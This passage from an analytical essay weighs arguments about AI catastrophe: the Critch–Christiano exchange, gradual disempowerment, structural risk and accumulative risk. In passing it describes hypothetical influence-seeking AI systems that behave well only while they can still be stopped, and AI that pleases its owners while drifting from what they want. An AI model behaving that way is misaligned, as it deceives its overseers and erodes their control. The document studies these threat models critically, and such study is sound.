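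As evidence that safety is already losing, he describes how AI research moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that learn for themselves and that their makers understand less well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same thinking to future systems, arguing that an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more capable but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control. The history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that they would give up obedience, since customers would notice that loss much sooner.

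Boudry and Friederich press this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, comparing AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Farmers have selected cattle for thousands of years and made them docile. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a rival, so AI doesn't have to evolve through small blind changes. Fierce competition between companies could therefore produce obedient machines. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would be a grave danger.

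The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since made a similar distinction. According to Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. They also warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks they overestimate how close the ecosystem scenario is.

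Breeding is less reassuring than it sounds, because breeders select for what they want. People have bred dogs to guard and fight as well as to be gentle. A company could breed an AI system that obeys it perfectly and is bad for everyone else, without the system ever going feral. Hendrycks also expects people to lose the breeder's role gradually as AI systems take over designing new ones.

### Where would an aligned company go wrong?

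Christiano didn't believe that competition alone could produce the ending of Critch's story. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, all to benefit its shareholders. He asked Critch to identify when such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If oxygen were running out, in his view, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board and work to save the shareholders' lives.

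Critch answered with an account of how a board might give up control. At first the directors meet regularly with the AI chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without consulting them. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but no board wants to be the only one that does. Critch called this a failure of bargaining between companies.

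To Christiano, an AI is a textbook case of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving further from what they want. Critch thought of alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people cared about and the losses multiplied, practically nothing would remain. That calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way, but an AI that really wanted to serve its owners would help them correct them.

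They also disagreed about how much owners would lose by keeping human values. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger. An owner with two-thirds of the original share in an economy 10,000 times larger is enormously rich. Like Bostrom's hobbyists, who spend part of their resources on things they value, such owners are in danger only if somebody can take their property. Christiano therefore thought the real threats were war and insecure property rights.

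Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values, and a group forming within one of them that cares only about efficiency. The group has too small an advantage to alarm anyone, but it gradually comes to dominate its own culture, and the rival culture copies it to keep up. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake should beat people who want a good life and invest sensibly. Critch replied that it is easier to cooperate on a simple aim such as production than on complicated human values. Christiano pointed out that competing manufacturers don't give each other their secrets, and he asked for a concrete example of such cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he never described in detail how such deals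 would overwhelm the people the firms were acting for.

Another participant thought governments would step in. A few large powers control most of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn these powers, which are few enough to strike a deal. Someone else objected that an honest adviser can still be wrong. Leaders might trust a system with military decisions because it does so well at everything else, and it might commit them to automatic retaliation because it wrongly judged this to be safe.

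Christiano's argument about shareholders is stronger than Critch's. Critch shows how directors could lose track of a company, but not why a company still run to serve them would let them die. The exchange offers less reassurance to people who own no shares, because even a perfectly aligned company owes them only what the law requires and, in the production web, doesn't need their work.

Critch's and Christiano's estimates reflect their disagreement. Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a gradual race in which two or more cultures give up control over their technology until humanity dies out this century, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. Christiano, in his interview with Filan for AXRP (2021), guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought a complete failure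 would lose nearly all of the future's value.

### What solving alignment or coordination would remove

If researchers solved alignment, so that every AI system did what its owner really wanted, Christiano's influence-seeking systems would disappear, and so would the sudden breakdown in his 2019 story. Automated systems might still fail together in a crisis, but afterwards they would help people rebuild. His 2021 story would no longer hold either, since he says that every machine in it is misaligned. More of his worry about measurement would remain. In the burglary example, an aligned system would tell the police chief that the new form was hiding crime, but a chief who only wanted better figures might welcome that, and the system would keep using the form.

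If Christiano is right, Critch's story would lose its ending but keep much of its middle. Companies would still replace their workers and outpace their regulators, and countries would still relax their rules to attract business. Later arguments about gradual disempowerment are attempts to get from these developments to a catastrophe without misaligned AI.

If alignment stayed unsolved but companies and states could make and keep agreements, the boards in Critch's story could all keep meeting, and the production web would probably never become a closed loop. The selection pressure Hendrycks describes would lose most of its force, because no company would have to choose the more ruthless system to survive. Christiano agreed that an international deal to stop, perhaps with AI systems as negotiators, might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster in his 2021 story.

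But an agreement can only cover dangers that its members recognise. In the 2019 story, the people who would have to call for a halt can't agree that anything is wrong, and influence-seeking systems behave well as long as anyone can stop them. Coordination would give people time to look for the fault before they depended on the machines, but it wouldn't guarantee that they found it.

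## Gradual disempowerment: how institutions could stop needing people

Christiano asked Critch why a company run for its owners would let them die, and he never got a full answer. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud came at the problem from the other side. They asked why companies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do now, and answered that these institutions can't yet run without people. If AI removes that dependence, institutions may stop serving people even though every AI system does what its operator wants. The conference version of their paper, *Position*, followed that summer. The argument has six steps:

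1. People live within large systems, such as economies and states, that shape the future and broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
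4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect events, and perhaps unable to stay alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

No AI system in these steps has to deceive anyone or seek power. Kulveit and his co-authors worry here about the alignment of economies, cultures and states.

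### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit control that people have because institutions rely on them. A bank with human loan officers is subject to both. Customers who dislike it can move their money, and voters can elect a government that regulates it. The bank also relies on its several hundred loan officers to do the lending. If the directors order them to lend on terms that will ruin customers, some will refuse, resign or tell a journalist. The directors know this, so they seldom give such orders.

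Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has to organise it and no large economy or state has ever run without it. Once the bank has replaced its loan officers with an AI system, the system will carry out the directors' order. Customers can still leave and voters can still vote, but these explicit controls depend partly on implicit control. Customers need an income to influence a company, and most people get theirs from work. An election changes the government only if officials carry out the result and soldiers refuse to back the loser.

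Votes can protect people who don't work. Few pensioners have jobs, yet governments in rich democracies protect their incomes, partly because so many of them vote. But pensioners live among millions of workers who pay taxes, staff the ministries and expect to grow old themselves. The gradual disempowerment argument concerns a society in which hardly anyone works, and no country has been in that situation.

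Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who has also worked on AI safety at Anthropic, used clickbait videos to illustrate the fourth step in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, released in January 2026. People who make these videos know they are wasting viewers' time, and many viewers regret watching. But anyone who switches to longer, more educational videos loses viewers to those who don't. If every video-maker had an obedient AI, they would make better clickbait. AI could also help people see the problem and agree on a way out, and Duvenaud didn't claim to know which effect would be stronger in the long run.

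### The economy

In the United States, pay for human work comes to about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending to about 70%. Spending is higher because people also spend pensions, benefits and investment income. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much the economy depends on ordinary people's work and spending. Firms pay workers, who buy what they want, and the firms they buy from grow.

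Firms would weaken this loop for ordinary commercial reasons. A firm that needs a thousand more accountants has to compete for people who spent years training, but it can copy an AI accountant in minutes. A firm that doesn't do this when its rivals do will lose business. Firms can also install software faster than regulators can write rules. The supply of skilled people may shrink before AI can fully replace them, because students who think AI will soon do the accounts will study something else, and investors will put their money into machines instead of training.

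In the interview, Duvenaud added that institutions would face moral pressure to replace people. Once machines perform surgery more safely than people, a hospital that lets a human surgeon operate will look reckless. So even a society that values human workers may push them out of any important job.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Workers now receive 100 units, so they are two-thirds richer, but they are relatively disempowered because firms get most of their revenue from other buyers and have much less reason to care what workers want. If the share instead falls to 2%, workers receive 20 units, a third of what they had, and they have to bid against AI firms for land and electricity. Some of them may be unable to afford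 food or housing, which is absolute disempowerment.

Workers can also own shares, and if people own all the AI firms, all the profits belong to people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, asked why that wouldn't be enough protection. Duvenaud compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They had land and political connections, and they knew many of the entrepreneurs, but somehow they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is weakened by the fact that some aristocratic families grew very rich from coal under their estates or from land in London, and those who declined mostly did so over several generations, with their property rights intact.

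His modern example was that ordinary investors couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. By then its private investors had already received the gains from its early growth, so the example still shows how a small group can capture the profits from a boom without anyone planning it.

Duvenaud expects daily life to improve at first, perhaps for a long time. Goods and services become cheap, and people who have left the economy enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The danger comes when the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, such as land or power, becomes scarce. A family living quietly on an acre of land may then seem "criminally decadent", because the same acre and sunlight could run millions of digital minds that many people find more deserving.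 He doesn't consider this pressure far-fetched, because property taxes already push some old people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

Wiblin objected that machines could leave people half of the Earth and give up almost nothing, because the planet is tiny compared with the resources of space. Duvenaud replied that somebody has to make that promise and keep it. A single authority that speaks for the whole machine economy can set aside a reserve for people, but without one, each neighbour of the reserve gains by taking a little of it. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. In December 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he returned to the erosion of property rights.

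### Culture

Culture here includes beliefs, customs, stories and art. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as something that evolves, because people copy some ideas more than others. An idea can spread widely and still harm the people who hold it. Until now that harm has been limited, because an idea that ruins its holders eventually has no one left to spread it.

Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex. But only an elite of them had to be celibate, and the sect disappeared after a crusade and decades of inquisition. The Shakers, an American sect, are a better example. They required everyone to be celibate, so they depended on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members before the Civil War and have only a handful today.

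AI systems could keep ideas going without people. They can already write, talk and persuade, and if they come to deal mostly with each other, they could spread ideas among themselves that few people hold or even know about. Tom Davidson disputes much of the wider argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls it "a great point" that culture has had to keep people economically productive, and that this limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

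People adopt AI culture because they like it. A machine can write a song for one listener at almost no cost, and an AI companion is available at any hour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to retire GPT-4o, but so many users had become attached to the older model that the company brought it back. Nobody at OpenAI had planned this reaction, but Duvenaud takes it as an early sign that people will campaign to give resources to AI systems. He agreed that it wasn't disempowerment, because users got the model they wanted. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the campaign only delayed its retirement by about six months.

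Under relative disempowerment, people would have more entertainment and company than ever, but machines would exchange most new ideas among themselves, and people wouldn't understand them. Davidson argued that people with money would still be major buyers of culture, so AI systems would keep making what they like. Duvenaud agreed that this would hold as long as people keep their money, but he expects human taste to become a niche within a far larger machine culture.

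Absolute disempowerment would mean that harmful ideas spread unchecked until people gave up things they need to survive. Duvenaud imagines the public coming to see any preference for humans over AI as a prejudice like racism. Anyone who wanted land or income reserved for humans would then look selfish and backward. If people could still veto important decisions, machines that could change people's minds or pass as human voters would have a large advantage.

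### The state

A government needs people to pay taxes, fight and run its offices, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by a group of Soviet leaders collapsed within three days, partly because the commanders of an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation removes refusals like this. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages also has less reason to keep its citizens productive or content, a problem already seen in some oil states.

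In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries largely because free and educated citizens made them richer and stronger. He cites Allan Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began educating ordinary people in the 1700s because it wanted mass armies with muskets, even though the elite disliked this. If military competition helped give people schooling and rights, it could also lead states to withdraw both once they no longer need people.

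The protection Duvenaud describes is weak. He says that even the worst governments have killed only a small fraction of their people, and he mentions Cambodia as perhaps the worst. The Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a fifth of the population in under four years, while depending on the survivors to grow rice. Rulers who need workers can still do without a great many of them. But Duvenaud's argument requires only that things could get worse for people whom the government doesn't need at all.

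Governments have several reasons to automate. Rival states may do it first and become better armed. AI can process benefit claims faster than clerks and watch a restless population more cheaply than police. Politicians with AI advisers will probably do their jobs better, so voters may feel better represented for a while. Duvenaud expects many candidates to promise that humans will stay in charge. Voters will keep electing these candidates, who will repeatedly fail to keep the promise because no government can slow automation much without falling behind.

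He also thinks unemployment will make citizens harder to govern. States can put up with protest today partly because most protesters have to go back to work. If 30% or 40% of adults have nothing else to do, and AI to help them organise, he expects governments to restrict protest just to keep functioning. He also expects people to lose leverage, and gives the example of the Canadian truckers who blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks in 2022 over a vaccine rule. In an automated economy, they would have had no trucks. But their leverage was limited even with trucks, since the government used emergency powers to clear them out.

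Wiblin doubted that competition between states would be fierce enough to make a prime minister suspend people's rights. Researchers have begun to debate this with formal models. At a 2025 workshop that Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker presented work on how rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens. Another participant responded with a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare. Duvenaud was pleased that someone had finally stated a position clearly enough to be rebutted.

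In a state where people had lost only relative power, elections would continue and public services might be excellent, but AI systems would draft and apply laws too long and complicated for citizens to follow, and changing the party in office would change little. If people lost power absolutely, the state could stop feeding them or take their homes, and they would have no way to prevent it. The state could also fall to a coup. At present, if somebody announces a new president on the radio, people can ring a soldier they know to ask what is going on. With an army of robots, Duvenaud says, power belongs to whoever has the administrator's password, and outsiders may not be able to tell who that is.

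### Why one system may not rescue another

Societies often use one system to correct another. Governments break up monopolies, newspapers expose corrupt ministers, and customers boycott firms that mistreat their staff. So someone who accepts that wages may collapse can still hope voters will make the government step in.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between systems can harm people as easily as help them. A government can regulate a firm, but the firm can also lobby the government, pay for research and advertise. When people hold most of the money and do most of the work, much of that influence serves them. As AI firms grow, they will have more money to persuade politicians and the public that automation should continue, and each success will give them more money to do so.

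The different systems also face the same pressure to cut costs with AI. A newspaper that ought to warn readers about automation is doing so, and so is the ministry that ought to regulate automation. People can't count on a healthy institution to save a failing one if the same pressure is weakening both.

Fixing a problem in one part of society can also make people more dependent in another. Kulveit and colleagues use redistribution as an example. Suppose a man earns $50,000 a year and pays $12,000 of it in tax. AI takes over his work, so the government taxes AI firms and pays him $40,000, which is $2,000 more than he used to keep after tax. But the government used to lose $12,000 a year if he emigrated, and now it would save $40,000. He can't strike, because nobody needs his work. His security now depends entirely on the government being willing to keep paying him, just when it has less reason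 to listen to him.

Redistribution would still be far better than no income at all, and a well-run democracy might keep its promise for generations, as Norway has with its oil money. Duvenaud worries that the payments would turn politics into a competition between groups for money. Today one person can get rich without making a neighbour poorer. If everyone lived on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to every person), the main way to get ahead would be to persuade the government that your group deserves more. He compares citizens to baby birds cheeping for the same food. The government would also have to decide who counts as a person when it makes payments, and perhaps how many children each family may have. He concedes that people might sometimes gain by working together to enlarge the total.

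Aligned AI could warn people about this, which Duvenaud calls the biggest reason for hope. But a warning isn't enough if nobody can act on it alone. Many Europeans saw the First World War coming, and some of the steps they took to protect themselves made it more likely. Governments may also keep the most capable AI for themselves. They already have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and he expects them to also stop it from helping people organise effective protests. The AI that citizens turned to for advice would then be following the government's rules.

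### Remedies without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. Researchers could measure how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how much income goes to human work or how many important decisions people make. Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of some decisions and taxing AI profits more heavily. They could also strengthen people's influence, with faster and more representative forms of democracy and with AI systems that represent individual citizens. The fourth response, which Kulveit and colleagues call system-wide alignment, is research into how to keep a whole civilisation, rather than a single AI system, working for people.

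*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the process it describes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, praised the paper for stating a problem he had struggled to explain. He agreed that nobody has a solution, and all the options he could see looked "horrible, perhaps unthinkably so".

The competition that creates the problem also makes most of these proposals hard to adopt. A country that requires a human official to approve each decision will decide more slowly than one that doesn't, so limits on AI need agreement between rivals. Duvenaud argues that people now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating. He thinks AI should make coordination much easier, perhaps by enforcing treaties that all sides can inspect, but that people may have little influence left by the time this happens. He also worries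 that the new methods will be easier for machines to use than for people.

Delaying the technology would avoid the race. Krueger goes to conferences in a T-shirt that reads "Just don't build AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can. Duvenaud says all six of them now agree that delaying much more powerful systems would be good if everyone could coordinate on it. He doubts that such a delay is feasible and fears that in practice governments would take over the work themselves, which he considers barely better than the present race.

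*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later developed the idea of system-wide alignment. Duvenaud is one of its more than thirty co-authors. It proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, using "thick models of value". A thin model might record only that someone keeps clicking on videos about a celebrity's divorce, while a thick one would try to represent what that person thinks is worth caring about. The paper addresses what institutions should aim at, but leaves open why a company under pressure from competitors would adopt the better aim.

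### Looking for evidence

Duvenaud and Douglas have since helped to look for disempowerment in individual conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or let it take decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

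Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues don't know what caused the increase, and note that the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. The high ratings are more worrying than the increase, because companies train AI partly on what users approve of.

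A person who lets Claude write a love letter doesn't lose any influence over the government by doing so, but Sharma and colleagues link this kind of personal reliance to a loss of influence over institutions through competition at work. Before AI replaces workers outright, they expect people who work with AI to outcompete people who work alone. If those who work with AI have stopped checking whether the results match their own values, important work could begin to drift from human values while humans are still officially doing it. This is a reasonable guess about how the process might start, but the conversations don't show that it has.

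Measuring the later stages is harder. Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions on which forecasters could disagree in public. Duvenaud, who has only a small part in it, described the difficulties to 80,000 Hours. He had suggested watching for a fall in sexually transmitted diseases, which might mean that people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting each other, but could also mean that public health had improved. Humanity's share of income looks like a better measure, but it would be hard to define if part-human, part-machine beings claimed to be human. Indicators could also look good until just before a disaster, as a farmer treats a turkey well every day until he kills it.

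*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that measures of AI use don't show whether people have lost control. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting much more of what they want done. The essay suggests also interviewing the people involved. Interviews would help with programmers, who can say whether they still understand their software, but less with a whole electorate, whose members may feel well served by a government they could no longer remove.

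Duvenaud and several colleagues, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, are trying to test forecasting methods against the past by training language models only on text from before a certain year, such as 1930. They can then ask a model to predict the headlines of 1940 and check its predictions. If a method works on the past, they can use it with a current model to forecast 2035. Facts from later years keep getting into the old text, and Duvenaud accepts that the coming decades may be harder to predict than the 1930s were.

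Kulveit argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that when economists write about a world with AGI, they usually let the numbers change but keep the structure of society as it is. An economist might model wages falling almost to zero, for example, while assuming that courts still protect everyone's savings. Kulveit grants that this habit mostly served economists well with earlier technologies. The gradual disempowerment argument is largely about whether courts would continue to protect those savings.

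Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By "doom" he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, whether or not people are still alive. Most of that figure comes from his belief that competition will probably defeat attempts to coordinate, and he told listeners not to take his view on that very seriously. The figure also depends on his values, and he would put it at only 5% or 10% if he thought a thriving civilisation of competing machines was a good outcome. He thinks the most likely future is a mixture, in which people lose some influence gradually and then an AI system or a small group takes over quickly.

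Someone could accept the distinction between explicit and implicit control and still reject his estimate. For the full argument to hold, AI must replace people in nearly all the work that institutions depend on, because rulers who still need some of their citizens have a reason to keep them alive and cooperative. Votes and purchases must then fail as protection, perhaps because AI has changed what people want. The loss of control must also be permanent, although people could in principle reverse each small step towards it. Finally, obedient AI systems must be enough to cause a catastrophe, without help from systems that seek power for themselves.

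## Structural and accumulative risk

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, obedient AI systems could still lead to disaster because they change how much companies and governments need people. Six years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described a broader class of such dangers in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where analysts can find a machine to repair or a person to punish. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look for structural risk as well, by asking how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions.

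Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies relied on railways to mobilise, and the timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this rigidity helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.

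### Finding hidden submarines

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example for AI is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Submarines provide much of that ability because they are hard to find. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and a rival has a 10% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the rival will find all four only once in 10,000 attempts. If AI that combines sonar and satellite data raises each chance to 90%, the rival will find all four about two-thirds of the time.

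Even if the tracking system is accurate and belongs to a cautious government, the country with the submarines now has to expect to lose them if war comes. In a crisis, its leaders have a reason to fire first, and the rival's leaders, who know this, have a reason to attack before that happens. The two sides could then fight a nuclear war without using any AI weapons. An analyst looking for accidents would miss this danger, because they would ask whether the system might mistake a whale for a submarine and recommend more testing. An analyst looking for misuse would also miss it, since they would worry about an aggressive leader planning a surprise attack and recommend stricter control over who can use the system.

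Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it is not yet clear how plausible this is. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that the mere suspicion that a rival could destroy a country's nuclear forces could upset the balance. But countries can respond to better tracking. During the Cold War, American listening devices on the seabed tracked many Soviet submarines, so the Soviet navy built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines in defended waters near home. AI might also help submarines hide.

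Replacing one leader with a more careful one would not help much, since the successor would face the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that this is essentially Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process.

Social pressures also shape how machines behave. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering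 closing their unit.

Governments can change such pressures through regulation and liability law. Pressures between states are harder to change because no authority stands above them, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol, which still protects the ozone layer. So a structural risk can be very hard to remove without being inevitable. It also need not be existential, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other examples include monopolies and the loss of privacy.

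### How far the concept stretches

Kilian has since tried to turn this perspective into a framework with three overlapping categories. In the first, social conditions make AI more dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, AI changes society, as it would by making submarines easier to find. The third is harmful feedback loops, in which each change provokes the next. He gives the example of American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which came partly from distrust of China's military plans. The limits created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Kilian considers such loops especially dangerous because they can escalate, and he traces structural risks to trust, power and incentives.

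Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. His main example of AI changing society is social media, whose algorithms he says are widely believed to drive political polarisation. But when researchers gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no significant change in polarisation. This weakens the claim, though it doesn't rule out slower effects or effects in countries with weaker institutions.

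A bigger difficulty is that almost any AI risk has some structural cause. Kilian accepts this and thinks structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The label can also affect who gets blamed. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. In the Uber case, engineers switched off a brake and managers let them, and a good account of the pressure on them should not excuse either group.

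The structural perspective on risk is still useful for defending a catastrophe argument that assumes slow progress, because it explains how sensible people with time to think could keep making a situation worse. It gives no indication of how bad the situation will get.

### How smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025) distinguishes "decisive" risk, the usual picture of a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* uses the distinction to argue for considering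 a wider range of ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh bases her account on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A disturbance starts in one part, grows as it spreads to others, and may push the whole system into a different state. The flash crash of 2010 ended before that happened. If prices had kept falling for long enough, banks might have stopped lending to each other, and companies with no connection to the trading programs might have been unable to pay their staff.

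She treats the world as a network of such systems and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. In the decisive picture, a superintelligence would affect all of them at once and push them in the same direction. In the accumulative picture, different AI systems each damage part of the network, and the damage combines where the parts connect. For example, a government that loses tax revenue because of automation has less to spend on defending its power stations against hackers.

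Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for five groups of harm:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants and fake videos spread so much personalised propaganda that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
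- **Surveillance and lost trust:** democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic destabilisation:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems collect personal data on everyone and single some people out for unfair treatment.

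Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe official instructions, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions they weren't built for. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

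Two blackouts in New York show that the same kind of shock can have different effects. During the blackout of July 1977, when the city was close to bankruptcy and unemployment was high, people looted more than 1,500 shops and set about a thousand fires. During a much larger blackout in August 2003, the city stayed mostly calm. The comparison is imperfect, because the 1977 blackout began at night, but it supports the idea that a weakened society copes worse with shocks. New York also recovered from the 1977 blackout, with help from the rest of the country, which still had power.

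The combined effect of the harms depends on how a society's protections are arranged. Suppose recovery from a blackout requires repair crews, telephones, banks, police and public trust, and each has a 95% chance of working. All five will work about 77% of the time. If AI harms reduce each chance to 70%, all five will work only 17% of the time, although no single protection has become useless. But if any one of the five is enough to prevent the worst outcome, the chance that all of them fail rises from about one in three million to only about one in 400. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore stronger where institutions depend on one another than where they can substitute for one another.

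### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would make a collapse permanent, and she leaves how to set critical thresholds to later research. Without those thresholds, her scenario may show only that many bad things could happen at once. She says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

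Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the missing step in an argument for existential catastrophe is showing why recovery would fail. Financial collapse, regional war and even an unprecedented global disaster can leave survivors who rebuild. Evidence that AI could cause the first disaster isn't evidence that recovery would fail.

Kasirzadeh anticipates part of this objection, that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that Covid quickly spread from one region to affect economies everywhere. Covid shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is a poor example of permanent damage, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. Connections also helped people recover, because laboratories in several countries shared data and produced vaccines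 within a year.

Kasirzadeh's better reply to the complaint about coincidence is that the harms would not be independent. If each of the five independently had a 20% chance of becoming severe, all five would do so about once in 3,000 cases. But people who have lost their jobs may be easier to manipulate, and a government that fears unrest may watch its citizens more closely. If the first harm still had a 20% chance but each of the others had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had occurred, all five would become severe about once in 40 cases. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a "perfect storm" might be less unlikely than it sounds. The second figure assumes that each harm makes the next more likely. Unemployment might instead lead voters to demand limits on automation, and Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh leaves such resistance out.

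The lack of a known threshold doesn't prove that none exists. When Canada closed its collapsed Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, it expected the closure to last two years. It lasted 32, and nobody had known beforehand how much fishing would be too much. A society might also pass a point of no return without noticing. But Newfoundland's fishing towns had the rest of Canada to support them. To be permanent, a worldwide collapse would have to leave people without such help for so long that they could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh's scenario makes a global disaster plausible but doesn't show that it would be permanent.

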